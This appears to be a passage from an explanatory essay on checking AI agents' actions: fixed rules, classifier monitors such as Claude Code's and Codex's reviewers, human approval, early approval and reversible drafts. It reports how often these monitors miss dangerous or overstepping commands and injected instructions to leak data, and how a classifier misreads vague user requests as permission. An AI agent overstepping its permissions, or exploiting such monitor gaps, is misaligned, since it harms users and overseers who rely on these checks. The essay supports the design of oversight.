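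How often these models miss a dangerous action depends on the test. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers, and 17% of the real cases of overstepping mentioned earlier. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overstepping and 0.7% of cases in which hidden instructions told the agent to leak data or run an attacker's code.

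In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the company ties each approval to an exact action, a fixed rule can check for permission, and the model only has to judge the content.

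Checking an action with a model also takes longer than checking it with a rule. *NOMOS* rebuilt a system in which a model checks every change. That system added 74% to the average running time of the paper's simulations, while the paper's own gate took microseconds.

### Asking a person

A person can have information that the rule and the model lack, such as a call from the caterer yesterday about a new bank account. This is probably why products still require people to approve purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, buy things. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The shop receives a substitute card number, which keeps the real one hidden from both the shop and the agent.

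The fingerprint shows who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the list. According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, but Forestell, a Visa executive, asked what would happen when they had to give that approval a thousand times.

Evidence from programmers suggests that human approval adds little to a classifier's checks. Claude Code's users approve almost every request, and Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked just six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with the classifier alone to only 89.6%.

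Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That makes sense if they review only a few, since an attentive expert would probably catch more problems than a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

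| Check | Bad actions missed | Good work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules (AgentDojo) | 30% of successful attacks | 29% of runs |
| Known-account rule (AgentDojo banking) | 30% of successful attacks | 24% of runs |
| Claude Code's classifier | 11% of planted commands | 0.4% of calls |
| Codex's reviewer | 10% of artificial overstepping | At most about 0.9% of requests |
| Paid testers | 86% of planted commands | Not measured |

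The figure for how much good work Codex's reviewer stops is based on requests that users had approved. People approve almost everything, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of those requests.

The rules look much worse than the classifiers partly because their wrongful stops are measured per session rather than per call. A classifier that wrongly stops 0.4% of calls will wrongly stop at least one call in about 55% of sessions with 200 calls. How much a wrongful stop disrupts the work matters more. If the agent can find another way within seconds, the company can accept many more stops than if each one has to wait overnight for a manager.

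For the training day, a rule should check the payment and a model should check the email. A person should decide only the cases that the rule can't settle or the model flags as doubtful. The model shouldn't be able to overrule the rule. In Claude Code, for example, companies can now list actions that its classifier may never approve, even if a user asks for them.

### Shortening the wait

A check takes less time out of the agent's work if it starts early. Suppose a manager usually takes twenty minutes to approve a new caterer, and the agent still needs fifteen minutes to choose the menu and write the order. If the agent sends the account number and the price as soon as it has them, it waits five minutes instead of twenty:

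waiting time = the larger of 0 and (time to check − time the agent still needs)

Only details that are already settled can go to the manager early, because the approval won't cover a changed price.

The manager can also give a single approval for a limited class of actions. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a payment token that has a maximum amount and an expiry date and can't be used outside the purchase the user approved. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. For the training day, the manager might approve "up to $600 in total to this hotel and this caterer, until Friday". Splitting a payment wouldn't get around this limit, because it applies to the total.

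Many existing approvals are too broad. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT asks permission to act in a connected app, users may be able to allow one action, allow all low-risk actions from then on or, for some personal accounts, always allow the action. Anthropic found that nearly half of the people using its coding agent, Claude Code, from the command line had written their own rules for skipping approval, and many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run. Such rules allow almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data, so Claude Code's automatic mode ignores them. OpenAI recommends approving precise commands instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

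Rehearsing an action can make it quicker to check. *Cordon* gives an agent a private copy of the workspace, where it can carry out a deletion without touching the real files. The reviewer might then see that the command would remove three temporary files and last year's contracts, which is easier to judge than the command alone. More simply, Claude Code gives its classifier a list of unsaved changes before certain commands that discard work. Rehearsing is less useful for a payment, because the details are already visible and the reviewer has to judge whether the account is genuine.

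The best solution is often to have the agent do something reversible instead. It can save an invitation as a draft, schedule a payment for the next day, or move a file to a recycle bin that empties after thirty days. The agent finishes its part immediately, and somebody checks the result before it becomes final. A stop button isn't a substitute for this, since Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* tells people using the company's agent that pressing stop may not work and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached an outside system.

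Someone still needs to review drafts and scheduled payments before they go out. If a manager releases forty drafts with one click every evening, the agent spends less time waiting, but nobody has checked them. The company could have a model read all forty and put the doubtful ones at the top of the manager's list.

### How much reaches the gate

One objection to all this is that everything important has an outside effect, so every important action will end up waiting at the gate. The available figures suggest that the queue is short, at least for coding agents. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI:

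| Out of 10,000 actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

An agent that takes 200 actions in an afternoon would therefore need about fourteen reviews. If each took five seconds, the agent would lose a little over a minute. It would have to stop and ask its user about once every seventeen afternoons, compared with about fourteen times every afternoon under manual approval.

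Most of the 720 reviewed actions could probably have been undone, since only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Many review requests are for ordinary actions like fetching a web page. OpenAI advises users who see too many of these requests to adjust what the sandbox allows before making the reviewer more lenient. The reviewer never sees the other 9,280 actions, so they are safe only if the sandbox contains their effects.

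The objection is stronger for an agent whose main job is to pay bills or answer customers, because most of its tasks end with an effect outside the company, as the banking tests showed. But those effects don't all need the same check. If the agent pays 100 invoices a day and 95 go to accounts on file for amounts that match an order, a rule can approve those 95 in well under a second. A person who spends three minutes on each of the other five needs 15 minutes a day and has time to phone a supplier whose account number has changed.
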